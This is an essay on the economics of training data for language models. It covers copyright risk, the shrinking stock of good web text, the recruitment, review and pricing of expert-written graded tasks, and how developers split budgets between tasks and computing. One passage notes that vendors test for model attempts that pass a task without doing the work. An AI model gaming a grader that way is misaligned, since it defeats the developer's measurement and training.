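The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. Under American law, owners who registered their copyright in time can choose statutory damages, which are normally at least $750 per work. If OpenAI lost on every work and the court counted each one separately, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. Even if the chance of owing $750 for a 1,000-token article is assumed to be only 1%, the expected cost is $7.50, about 9,000 times the cost of training on the article.

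Few web pages carry that kind of risk, because few have an owner who has registered them and can afford to sue. So the cost of permission is mostly for newspapers, books and reference works, which are also among the best-written text a developer can get. The number of lawsuits is still growing. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026), a summary from an association of copyright owners, reports eight new AI lawsuits that month.

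A victory for OpenAI would greatly reduce this risk, but it would not make all text free. A developer would still have to get a lawful copy, and fair use does not give it access to private archives. If OpenAI lost, developers would have to license text, remove it or set money aside for damages. They could also rely more on text in the public domain or released by its writers for general use. Open collections of such text already hold hundreds of billions to trillions of words, according to Kandpal and Raffel, but their mix of subjects differs greatly from that of the web.

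### How much good text remains

The best-known estimate of how much usable text the web holds comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from Epoch AI. They estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, assumed that 10% to 40% of it was good enough to train on, and allowed for using good text more than once. This gave the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If data sets kept growing as they had been, developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

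Kandpal and Raffel cite an Epoch figure that training sets were doubling every eight months, but the data sets that developers have published since then have grown much more slowly. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in the spring of 2024, so at that pace a leading model would now use about 240 trillion. NVIDIA and the K2 Team used no more than 20 trillion in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may use far more, but they don't publish the numbers.

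The open developers have not run out of text. Nearly half of K2-Horizon's main corpus is synthetic, even though its developers could have added trillions more human-written tokens from the web. They presumably expected the synthetic text to teach the model more than the leftover pages would. Their choice fits a shortage of good text better than a shortage of text overall.

Access to web text is also shrinking. More and more websites use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away, though Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that crawlers routinely ignore it. The Interconnects essay argues that open data is running out because platforms such as Reddit and Stack Overflow now charge for data that anyone could once collect. Large companies can pay, but university groups have to use old copies.

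Scarcity raises the price of the best text first because ordinary text can replace it only up to a point. Suppose that a million tokens of excellent text improve a model as much as three million tokens of ordinary text, and that the ordinary text is free and plentiful. If training costs $2.50 on the ordinary text and $0.83 on the excellent text, a developer should pay at most $1.67 for the excellent text, the amount it saves in computing.

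Once the developer has used the useful ordinary text, or more of it no longer helps, that limit disappears and the price of excellent text can rise towards the cost of the next best substitute. One candidate is model-written text, which the Interconnects essay priced at $7.50 per million tokens with GPT-4o. If model-written text is good enough, it keeps the price of human writing low too. Where it isn't, the owner of a specialised archive can charge much more, while the poorest web pages remain free because nobody wants them. David Ricardo explained farmland rent in a similar way in 1817. As a growing population forces farmers onto worse fields, the owners of the best fields can charge more, and the worst field in use earns no rent.

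Some text has no close substitute on the public web. The emails, drafts and accounts behind a dispute like the builder's are usually confidential, so an AI developer that wants such records has to either persuade a company to sell them or pay a lawyer to write fictional ones.

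## What expert-made data costs and why it is slow to produce

Suppose the developer pays for a lawyer, ordering the builder's folder from a specialist vendor as one graded task among thousands. The vendor's bill covers the lawyer's writing, as well as the cost of finding and testing the lawyer, having colleagues check the work, trying it out on a model, and producing the tasks that fail.

### From specification to delivery

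A developer begins by specifying the data it wants, such as memos on contract disputes that take a lawyer several hours to write and that its current model usually gets wrong. The experts often see little of this specification. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers, reports that supervisors refer to the buyer only as "the client". A lawyer who doesn't know what the model is for has to guess which mistakes matter most.

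The next step is recruitment. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants for GDPval, a set of 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and had to complete a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Candidates for *Xpertbench* (2026) took an exam in their field and then did a trial task under the project's real instructions. The vendor Mercor requires less for less specialised work. Applicants for its advertised job *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* have a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and then take a short paid test.

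The lawyer then writes the builder's folder, solves the case and turns the solution into a rubric. 科技迷M reports that for larger projects, Mercor has teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers play the staff of an imaginary company and write a hundred or more files. One worker described spending 16 hours a day on this for several days. Some vendors buy real files instead. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Humanlaya, a Chinese vendor, looks for bankrupt companies that had about 100 employees at their peak.

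The best figures on writing time come from NVIDIA's *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), for which a vendor recruited chemists, physicists, consultants and finance professionals to write 80 tasks. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, including the time to write 15 to 60 criteria, give a reason for each, and score three models' answers against the whole list.

In ProfBench, a reviewer had to approve each stage of the writing before the writer could go on to the next, and reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. Each GDPval task went through an automatic check by a model and an average of five human reviews. A generalist checked that the task followed the instructions, someone from the same occupation checked that a colleague could do it with the files supplied, and a third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. Even with this review, when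 two experts compared the same pieces of finished work, they agreed only 71% of the time.

The vendor then tests the task on a model. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at vendors and AI developers for Epoch AI in early 2026, and several wanted the model to pass at least 2% to 3% of the time. If the model never passes, the task may be impossible, so another expert has to solve it without seeing the answer. The vendor also looks for attempts where the model passes without doing the work. One founder said that closing such loopholes takes "many many iterations".

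A trial run can also test the rubric. In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models of very different sizes answer each Chinese legal question. They suspected the rubric if a small model outscored a large one or if the rubric didn't separate good answers from bad. An AI system proposed repairs for legal experts to approve, and the researchers discarded the items that still didn't work.

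Many items never make it into the finished dataset. Chen and colleagues paid for 872 and ended up with 649. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected academic questions meant to stump the best models of the time. From more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions stumped the models, and 2,500 passed two rounds of review. Coding tasks can have a similar yield. SemiAnalysis describes an automated process that produced 21,336 tasks from 450,000 proposed changes to public code. But a rejected candidate in that process wastes only a little computing, while a rejected legal task may have taken a lawyer two days.

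### Prices by the hour

In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Two research projects also price legal experts' time: *JudgmentBench* (2026) for lawyers hired through the vendor Snorkel AI, and *LexPilot* (2026) for annotators in China.

| Work | Dollars per hour | Source |
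|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to 400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicist | 170 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyer through Snorkel AI | 125 | *JudgmentBench* |
| Software engineer | up to 120 | PYMNTS |
| Generalist with a degree and some experience | 50–60 | Mercor |
| Legal expert with a master's degree, China | 15 | *LexPilot* |
| Undergraduate, China | 7 | *LexPilot* |

The $400 is close to the top of the market. The job board AITraining.jobs tracks these adverts, and its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) puts the median at $50 in early December, with most rates between $35 and $150. Pay for similar work varies widely between platforms. In law, medicine and finance, the site's *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. These are all advertised rates, and nobody outside the vendors knows how many hours they buy at each.

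JudgmentBench also used lawyers from partner law firms and valued their time at $1,000 an hour. If that is roughly what a client would pay, the most sought-after lawyers have little financial reason to write training tasks at $400, let alone $125.

Chinese experts cost far less. *PLawBench* (2026) used practising lawyers and doctoral students who had passed the national legal exam. Each question took them about three hours, and the estimated labour cost was just over 100 yuan per question, or around $5 an hour. These lower rates don't help a developer who needs the builder's case, which requires someone who knows American contract law.

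### Prices by the item

For a graded task, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a rough price of $200 to $2,000. Other items range from a few dollars to hundreds of thousands:

| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Lawyer's score or comparison of legal answers | $16 |
| Rubric for one clinical case | $30 |
| Legal question with a model answer and rubric, China | $237 |
| Record of a user's actions, China | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($150–$440) |
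| Record of office work with every step, China | 10,000 yuan ($1,500) |
| Graded task | $200–$2,000 |
| Unusually complex software task | $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product like Slack | $300,000 |

Some of these prices cover only wages. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. The $16 per judgment comes from JudgmentBench, where lawyers spent $48,500 worth of time making 3,069 judgments. LexRubric had three experts work on each question, at $44 to $74 per expert for each question. The total was about $154,000, or $177 per question started and $237 per question kept.

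In China, the buyer of a record of a user's actions pays for access to something the public web doesn't contain. Wages don't explain the price, because $150 to $440 would buy 10 to 29 hours of a legal expert's time at $15 an hour, and the record is often a by-product of an app that somebody already runs. According to 硅星人Pro, a friend at DeepSeek advised the founder of one such app, which was profitable, to give up on products and sell the data. When experts make the data to order, the quote is based on what they usually earn and how long the work takes, plus the cost of organising the work, writing the rubric, building the environment and fixing errors.

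An environment costs more than a task, but one environment can serve hundreds of tasks. A $300,000 copy of Slack used for 500 tasks would add $600 to the cost of each, and a $20,000 website used for 200 tasks would add $100. The developer can also reuse an environment for later models.

Exclusive rights make an environment or a set of tasks four to five times as expensive, according to two of the founders Barber and Denain interviewed. This is about what one would expect if the vendor could otherwise sell the same work to four or five developers.

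Experts can be rewarded with credit as well as money. Humanity's Last Exam had a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 for each of the test's 2,500 questions, but most questions won nothing. Humanity's Last Exam offered the writers of those questions co-authorship of the paper, which a vendor with a secret client cannot do.

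Buying the cheapest tasks can end up costing developers more. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task they train on (cited in Barber and Denain). A developer that skips a review to save $300 could waste that $2,400 if the task is faulty.

### The vendor's share

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a summary of reporting on the company's financial documents. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The developer's price is therefore

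price = wages / (1 − margin)

if wages are the only direct cost. With a margin of one third, an hour for which the expert gets $100 costs the developer $150. The other $50 isn't all profit, because vendors also have to pay recruiters, managers and engineers.

Margins differ between vendors. Innodata (2026), which is publicly traded, told investors that its adjusted gross margin was 49% in the same quarter. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, so the real difference between vendors may be smaller. Mercor expects its own margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If experts still got $100 an hour, the developer would pay $185 an hour in 2027 and $227 in 2030. Mercor may instead plan to reach those margins by selling products that need less labour per dollar of revenue. In July it announced that it was buying Deeptune, which designs environments.

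### Ten thousand tasks

If a developer orders 10,000 tasks that each take seven hours of expert time, including review, and experts earn $100 an hour, wages come to $7 million. If the vendor keeps a third of the price, the developer pays $10.5 million, or $1,050 per task. A team of 500 experts, each working 20 hours a week, would finish the order in seven weeks.

Seven hours is optimistic for long tasks. GDPval's tasks take a professional an average of 8.6 hours just to complete, so having a second expert solve one from scratch would use up more than the whole allowance. The table shows what happens if tasks take 15 hours, as in the middle of ProfBench's range, or if a quarter of them fail after all the work is done, as in LexRubric:

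| Assumption | Expert hours | Wages | Price | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours per task, none rejected | 70,000 | $7.0 million | $10.5 million | 7 |
| 7 hours, a quarter rejected | 93,000 | $9.3 million | $14.0 million | 9 |
| 15 hours, none rejected | 150,000 | $15.0 million | $22.5 million | 15 |
| 15 hours, a quarter rejected | 200,000 | $20.0 million | $30.0 million | 20 |

The work would take 20 weeks only if all 500 experts started on the first day and understood the instructions. If the vendor has to hire them first and accepts one applicant in ten, it needs 5,000 applicants. The estimate also assumes that the vendor pays for rejected work, as Chen and colleagues did. A vendor that refused to pay for it would lower its costs but might soon have trouble finding experts.

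### Why output is hard to raise

More money does bring in more work. In May 2026 Mercor was paying over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors a week, according to two of its engineers, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), in *When you go from $2 million a month*. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August it was paying 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day. If those numbers are comparable, payments doubled in three months with hardly any more people. Average weekly pay per contractor rose from about $470 to $930, which at $50 an hour is an increase from about 9 hours of work to 19.

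That source of growth soon reaches its limit when the experts have other jobs. The 20 clinicians who wrote the medical rubrics worked a total of 919 hours over five months, or about two hours a week each. At that pace, even 500 clinicians would need more than a year to work 70,000 hours.

Vendors disagree about how scarce experts are. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding them "isn't that hard" and that managing them and checking their work is the real problem. But Wang and colleagues struggled to recruit people such as physicists with both a doctorate and industry experience. A Mercor vice president told 硅星人Pro that building a network of experts has become hard because developers now want more than a good Python programmer. They also want to see how that person connects different tools inside a customer's system. Both accounts are probably right. There are plenty of lawyers, but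 far fewer who have handled construction disputes, write clearly and can find the point where a model goes wrong.

#### Review

Adding writers doesn't speed up an order if there aren't enough reviewers to check their work. Suppose each of the 10,000 tasks needs two hours of review. To finish in seven weeks, the vendor needs 143 reviewers working 20 hours a week. With only 60, it can approve 600 tasks a week, so the order takes almost 17 weeks.

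Good reviewers are hard to add quickly, because vendors usually find them by watching people work. OpenAI's researchers first read all the GDPval tasks themselves to find the best writers, then trained them as reviewers and the best reviewers as lead reviewers. PLawBench chose 17 of its 39 experts to lead the checking. Each promotion leaves one fewer good writer, and new recruits are likely to make more mistakes for the reviewers to find.

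Some expert review is slow even after the tasks have been written. Comparing two pieces of work for GDPval took an expert more than an hour. OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, so grading a single model took about 2,000 hours.

#### Harder tasks for better models

Tasks also lose value as models improve. Barber and Denain report that developers might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. This can happen quickly. When OpenAI published GDPval in autumn 2025, the best model's work matched or beat the human expert's on 47.6% of the tasks in the public set. By January 2026, SemiAnalysis put the best score at about 71%. GDPval is a test, but training tasks of the same difficulty would have become less useful over those months. So if an order takes 20 weeks, some of its tasks may be too easy for the model by the time they arrive.

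Replacements take longer to make, because writers have to discard more drafts that the model can already handle. If a draft takes d hours, a share s of drafts is hard enough, review takes r hours, and a share q passes review, then the average time per accepted task is

hours = (d/s + r) / q

With d = 2, s = 50%, r = 2 and q = 75%, that is 8 hours. If a better model reduces s to 20%, it is 16 hours, and the wage bill doubles although nobody's hourly rate has changed. (These inputs are invented, but in Humanity's Last Exam only about one attempt in five got past the models.)

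Newer tasks are also larger. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 tasks from Snorkel AI that take experts a median of 4 hours, compared with 2.34 hours for GDPval tasks, and have a median of six source files instead of one. The time estimates are rough, since OpenAI's own median for GDPval's public tasks is 5 hours.

A vendor also can't keep selling the same tasks to one customer. According to 硅星人Pro, a developer that buys 100,000 items may turn them into 300,000 by changing their form, and has no reason to buy the originals again. Once a vendor has delivered tasks for one branch of law, it has to start on another. The source material may stay useful longer than the questions. Once a model can find the email about the shop's best month, the lawyer can ask a harder question about the same folder.

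### Sudden stops and the quality of the work

Developers' orders arrive suddenly and can end suddenly. Katya, a writer using a pseudonym, enjoyed her first Mercor project and was paid well for it, but it was paused after two days and then cancelled, 科技迷M reports. On a later project, workers stopped whatever they were doing when a supervisor announced new tasks, because the tasks could run out before they got any. Her next job was almost the same as the first, but she also had to defeat the model, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Mercor's adverts warn that projects may end early. Clients can also stop work for reasons unrelated to the experts. Meta suspended its projects with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed them by July, according to 茄子.

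For now this doesn't seem to leave vendors short of applicants. In August 2025 the job site Handshake had 16% fewer postings than a year earlier and 26% more applications for each one, which leaves many graduates with few alternatives. But a vendor loses experience when it replaces someone. A new lawyer has to learn the guidelines, the rubric format and the model's weaknesses before their work is as good as their predecessor's.

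Time pressure can directly damage the data. One retail specialist had to write requests that a model would fail. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make the requests harder, and had another chatbot check that the result didn't look machine-written. The developer was paying for human judgment but got work that relied partly on chatbot suggestions. Vendors forbid this and watch for it, but there are no published figures on how often it happens, and interviews can't establish that.

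Other workers hide their hours. Chris, a television writer, read instructions with the timer off and kept working unpaid when he passed the time limit, because he had seen colleagues disappear from projects after saying a task took too long. If many people do this, the vendor records less time than tasks actually take, and managers may set the next limit even lower.

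## How to divide a budget between expert data, web text and computing

A budget does the most good when the last dollar spent on each input improves the model by the same amount. Suppose another $100,000 of legal tasks would raise a model's score on a law exam by 0.3 points, and another $100,000 of computing would raise it by 0.1. The developer should then move money from computing to tasks. As it does so, new tasks increasingly resemble old ones and the missing computing starts to hurt, until the two returns are equal and no further move helps. For every input that the developer buys,

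marginal value of one more item / cost of one more item = the same number

An input should get nothing if even its first dollar would help less than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

An expert-made task can improve a model far more than a web page does and still be the worse purchase. At a twelfth of a cent per page and $1,050 per task, the task is the better purchase only if it improves the model at least 1.3 million times as much.

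The rule applies to the last dollar spent on each input, so the totals can be very unequal. Barber and Denain expect developers to keep spending far more on computing than on environments, but that doesn't show that developers buy too few environments.

### Finding the balance

For web text and model size, the scaling law gives the balance directly. Since 1% more parameters costs as much computing as 1% more tokens, the best split is where each would lower the loss equally:

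aA/N^a = bB/D^b

With Epoch AI's refitted constants, the formula matches 15 trillion tokens with about 0.9 trillion parameters, or 16 tokens per parameter. Many developers train a smaller model on more text because they also have to pay to run the model whenever someone uses it, a cost the formula leaves out.

Nobody has a comparable formula for expert data, so developers have to experiment. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers test each vendor's data for a measurable gain and permanently drop vendors whose data fails. One team described by 硅星人Pro divided its model's abilities into more than 20 basic skills and 80 to 90 kinds of work. Its researchers add data for one skill or kind of work, adjust the proportions and check which abilities have improved.

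A developer can also buy examples in stages and stop when the gains get too small, but each stage needs another training run. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), buying in stages took five additional runs on average. Buying the maximum of 5,000 examples at once took one run but included examples the model didn't need. If a run costs $50 and an example $1 (both invented prices), five more runs are cheaper than 2,000 unnecessary examples. If a run costs $50,000, buying all the examples at once is cheaper.

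The exact split may not matter much. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) divided budgets of up to 15,000 examples between demonstrations and data for a second training stage, which used comparisons or graded tasks. On most of the skills they tested, 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits gave a score within 10% of the best. The good range for a small model usually worked for a larger one too, so a developer can save money by looking for it on a small model. But 10% is a generous margin, since a score of 81 would count as good when the best is 90. The models also had at most 14 billion parameters, and their training data matched the test, which makes results easier to predict.

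Small errors in the split should do little harm, because near the best split an extra dollar brings about the same improvement whether it goes to experts or computing. Large errors do much more harm. Suppose improvement equals 0.6 ln(spending on experts) + 0.4 ln(spending on computing), so that the best split is 60% for experts and 40% for computing. An even split then does as much harm as wasting 2% of the budget, while spending 20% on experts and 80% on computing does as much harm as wasting 32%.

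The best split also changes as developers run out of data that is easy to buy. In *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (2026), an excerpt from an episode of the Chinese-language podcast 硅谷101, a Scale AI researcher said that vendors had soon collected most of the easily obtained expert rubrics and that buyers now want environments. A Berkeley researcher in the same conversation thought rubrics for subjective expert judgments were still far from sufficient. The two partly agreed in the end, because the Scale AI researcher had mainly meant rubrics for written answers to chat questions.

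### Inputs that replace each other and inputs that need each other

Two inputs are substitutes if having more of one makes an extra unit of the other less valuable, and complements if it makes that unit more valuable. Two blog posts that explain penalty clauses are substitutes, so a developer should take the cheaper one. A graded task and the computing needed to attempt it are complements, so a developer that buys 1,000 tasks but has computing for only 500 has wasted half its purchase.

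Computing and expert-made tasks can be both substitutes and complements. A model can learn more from the same tasks by making more attempts, which is why Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* recommends reinforcement learning as a way to use computing in place of some expertise. But once the model passes a task every time, more attempts add nothing and only a new task will help.

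The distinction determines what a developer should do when prices change. In a standard economic formula, the elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily one input replaces another. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the ratio of spending on experts to spending on computing should change by a factor of

10^(1−σ)

With σ = 2, the inputs replace each other easily, and the ratio of spending on lawyers to spending on computing falls to a tenth. With σ = 0.5, they replace each other poorly and the ratio rises about threefold, so cheaper computing can be a reason to spend a larger share of the budget on lawyers. There seems to be no published estimate of σ for expert tasks and computing.

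Even for better-studied inputs, the recommended split depends on how a formula combines them. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) compares two laws for fine-tuning small search models. One adds separate penalties for model size and data, as the pre-training law does, and recommended a medium-sized model with about 41,000 examples. The other multiplies the two effects and predicts that enlarging the model is always about 1.46 times as efficient a use of computing as adding data. In a test, a larger model with 22,000 examples had an error of 0.690, compared with 0.720 for the medium-sized one, though it used 8% more computing. The comparison also left out the cost of pre-training the larger model, which is reasonable only if somebody else has already paid for it.

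### The argument for costly tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay much more for each graded task because tasks and computing are complements. Their case has three premises and a forecast:

1. At a fixed budget, buying more tasks means buying worse ones, which cover less ground and give the model less to learn from.
2. Training on a single task will soon take thousands of dollars of computing.
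3. A poor task wastes the computing spent on it, so a developer that economises on one input loses most of what it spends on the other.
4. Developers will therefore raise spending per task in proportion to computing per task, to a few thousand dollars by about August 2026.

The second premise rests on this sum:

500,000 tokens × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per task per run

Using the task five times, in experiments and final training runs, brings the total to $2,400. The $15 is the price customers paid for output from the model Grok 4, and Erdil and colleagues treat it as the income a developer gives up by using its chips for training. The 500,000 tokens are a projection from August 2025, when an attempt at an advanced task took about 100,000 tokens and Epoch AI had found that attempts were getting five times longer each year. At 100,000 tokens, five uses cost $480, so Erdil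 and colleagues thought it already made little sense to pay much less than $500 for a task.

The price of each training environment affects how many a developer can buy and how much it must then spend on computing. A 2025 essay, *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, calculates that $1 billion buys 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000. If each needs $2,400 of computing, training would cost another $24 billion for the cheaper set but only $240 million for the more expensive one.

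All three writers co-founded Mechanize, which sells such tasks. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) had announced four months earlier that the company would produce data for automating work. Mechanize can charge more if developers accept the argument, so the argument's numbers need checking.

### Testing the argument

Let p be the price of a task, c the computing spent on it over its lifetime, and s(p) the useful signal it gives. A budget of B pays for B/(p + c) tasks, so the developer should choose p to maximise

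s(p) / (p + c)

At the best price, s′(p) × (p + c) = s(p). What this implies depends on how quality improves with money.

If s = p^a, with a between 0 and 1, the best price is ac/(1 − a), which rises in exact proportion to computing, as Erdil and colleagues say. But on this curve, doubling the price always raises the signal by the same percentage. With a = 0.5, it adds 41%, even if the lawyer has already spent a month on the folder.

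Suppose instead that s = 1 − e^(−p/500). The first $500 then buys 63% of the highest possible quality, the next $500 another 23% and the next only 9%. The two curves lead to different prices:

| Computing per task | Best price if s = √p | Best price if s = 1 − e^(−p/500) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $290 |
| $480 | $480 | $560 |
| $2,400 | $2,400 | $1,030 |

When spending on computing rises from $100 to $2,400, the best price rises 24-fold on the first curve and less than fourfold on the second. So the conclusion that prices should keep pace with that spending depends on how quickly the gains in quality run out, and the essay gives no data on that.

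Very cheap tasks are poor value on both curves. On the second curve, with $2,400 of computing, a $1,030 task gives the most signal per dollar. A $100 task gives less than a third as much, a $500 task 86% and a $3,000 task 73%. A developer could therefore waste more by following the forecast than by paying about half the best price.

A task may also be worthless below some minimum cost. If the first $300 pays for documents and a working checker, the second curve gives a best price of about $820 with $100 of computing and $1,370 with $2,400. Good tasks would then be expensive even where computing is cheap. This version seems more realistic, because a faulty checker can make a task worse than useless.

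A high price doesn't guarantee that the money reaches the person doing the work. Huxiu describes an order worth five million yuan that passed through several subcontractors, until the price per item had fallen to 1.5 to 3 yuan (less than 50 cents). About 5% of the items were carefully made and the rest were padding. In such a case s(p) is low at any price, and a developer would gain more from checking deliveries than from paying more.

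### How much computing a task uses

The $2,400 is easy to challenge. A list price includes the seller's profit, so the chips cost the developer less than $15 per million tokens. Erdil and colleagues could reply that a developer gives up the whole $15, but that is true only if customers would have bought the same computing at that price. They also take the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, while DeepSeek reports 16 attempts per problem for R1-Zero. (Larger groups do exist. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.) The number of uses is uncertain too. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption, where the lower token price is itself assumed:

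| Assumptions | Computing per task |
|---|---|
| Original: 64 attempts, five uses, $15 per million tokens | $2,400 |
| Two uses | $960 |
| $5 per million tokens | $800 |
| 16 attempts | $600 |
| All three changes | $80 |

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* puts the computing cost of a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Erdil and colleagues' figures imply $7.50 per attempt. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog thought the lower of these two estimates was 10 to 100 times too low.

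A real training run falls in between. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, describes training the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 office tasks with about $500,000 of computing, or $278 per task. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Foody does not say what the tasks cost, but at $2,000 each, his example price for legal tasks, they would cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing. The risk of wasting $500,000 of computing can't justify paying that much for tasks used in a single run, although it might if several runs or several customers used them.

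The argument hardly applies to ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that training on one demonstration or comparison cost between $0.00002 and $0.0003, while paying a person to write or label it cost $0.50 to $1. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports a lower computing cost of $0.00001 per example, but its figure of $1.75 for an hour of training on 10,000 examples comes to nearly $0.0002 each. These experiments used small models and trained on each short example only a couple of times. A large model making 64 long attempts at a task uses far more computing.

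#### Cheap and varied tasks

A developer can afford more variety when computing costs little per task. If computing costs $80 per task, the developer can buy and use six $100 tasks for the total cost of one $1,000 task. If computing costs $2,400 per task, that number falls to about 1.4. Six rough tasks about leases, loans and building contracts might well teach a model more than one polished task about a late shop, as long as their checkers work.

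Erdil, one of the essay's writers, has since moved towards this view. In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a discussion from the first half of 2026, he says a typical training run uses each task perhaps a couple of times, because models need variety to generalise. The computing used on any one task is therefore "kind of small". His colleague Stephen Yang says developers want to buy cheaper training environments in very large quantities.

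Erdil now applies the argument mainly to evals, the private tests that developers use to compare versions of a model. A developer may test hundreds of versions and repeat each task dozens of times to reduce noise. By the essay's figures for tokens and price, running one task 24 times on each of 200 versions would cost $36,000 in computing. A mistake in the task could also lead researchers to choose the wrong training method, which would cost far more than a wasted attempt.

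#### Falling prices

Computing is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. On a set of hard mathematics problems, for example, a model in December 2025 needed about 5 million tokens to match the score an earlier model reached in April with 43 million. If a developer kept training models of the same ability on the same tasks, c would soon be small.

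But a developer training its best model wants harder tasks, which take longer. If attempts become five times as long in a year while the price per token halves, the computing cost per task is still 2.5 times as high. The objection based on Epoch AI's figure therefore applies more strongly to companies that train smaller models than to the leading developers.

Tasks may also become cheaper to make. Mechanize tells job applicants that its engineers spend most of their time prompting coding agents and that AI already automates part of task creation. If automation halved the cost of reaching any given quality, the best price on the second curve, with $2,400 of computing, would fall from $1,030 to about $640.

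### The forecast a year later

By August 2026, some developers were paying the few thousand dollars per task that Erdil and colleagues had predicted, but there is no evidence that this had become the usual price. Early in the year, the interviewees in Barber and Denain's survey mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000. Around August, Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that Mercor's tasks ranged from $50 to $10,000 and that some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month. Foody's example of $2,000 is close to the forecast, but it comes from a seller and isn't an average.

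Erdil and colleagues also predicted that full-time experts who spend months on a subject would replace large numbers of low-paid contractors. There has been some movement in this direction, with Handshake AI employing about 800 experts full time, according to Huxiu. But Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors in the month the forecast fell due. Developers seem to have added expensive tasks while continuing to buy cheap ones, as one would expect if computing per task varies widely and quality is worth more in some fields than others.

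### The cost of delay

A task that arrives after a training run has started is worth less to that run, and the calculations so far do not account for this.

Suppose a six-week run starts in four weeks, the vendor delivers tasks at an even rate, and a late task keeps a share of its value equal to the share of the run that remains when it arrives. In the cheapest version of the 10,000-task order, delivery takes seven weeks. About 5,700 tasks arrive before the start and the other 4,300 during the first three weeks of the run, when on average 75% of it remains. The order is worth as much as about 8,900 tasks delivered on time. The most demanding version costs $30 million and takes 20 weeks, so 2,000 tasks arrive before the start, 3,000 during the run and 5,000 after it ends. That order is worth as much as 3,500 tasks delivered on time, which raises the effective price per task from $3,000 to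 about $8,600.

For this run alone, the developer would do better to pay twice the price if the vendor could deliver everything before the run starts. The late tasks may still help the next model, unless they are too easy for it. A simulated website keeps its value longer. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of such websites, and that developers also keep records of earlier attempts for later mid-training.

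The developer could also postpone the run, but idle chips cost money. At $2 an hour each, 10,000 chips cost $3.4 million a week, nearly a third of the price of the cheapest order. The loss is smaller if the developer can use the chips for other work.

Buying data that a vendor has already made avoids the wait for custom work. Foody says Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on collections that it sells to several customers, and that newer AI companies tend to prefer these to custom work. A developer that buys one gives up exclusivity and gets tasks designed around the weaknesses of other developers' models. It may still be the better purchase shortly before a training run, even if custom tasks would have produced more improvement for the same money six months earlier.

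Supply delays also limit how closely a developer can follow the equal-return rule. When expert tasks bring the highest return, the developer should buy more of them, but vendors need time to recruit and train reviewers. Until supply catches up, the last dollar spent on experts may still return more than the last dollar spent on computing. Before every run, the developer has to choose again whether to pay more per task, accept worse tasks or spend the remaining money on computing.

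## How scarce good data is mixed with abundant text in training

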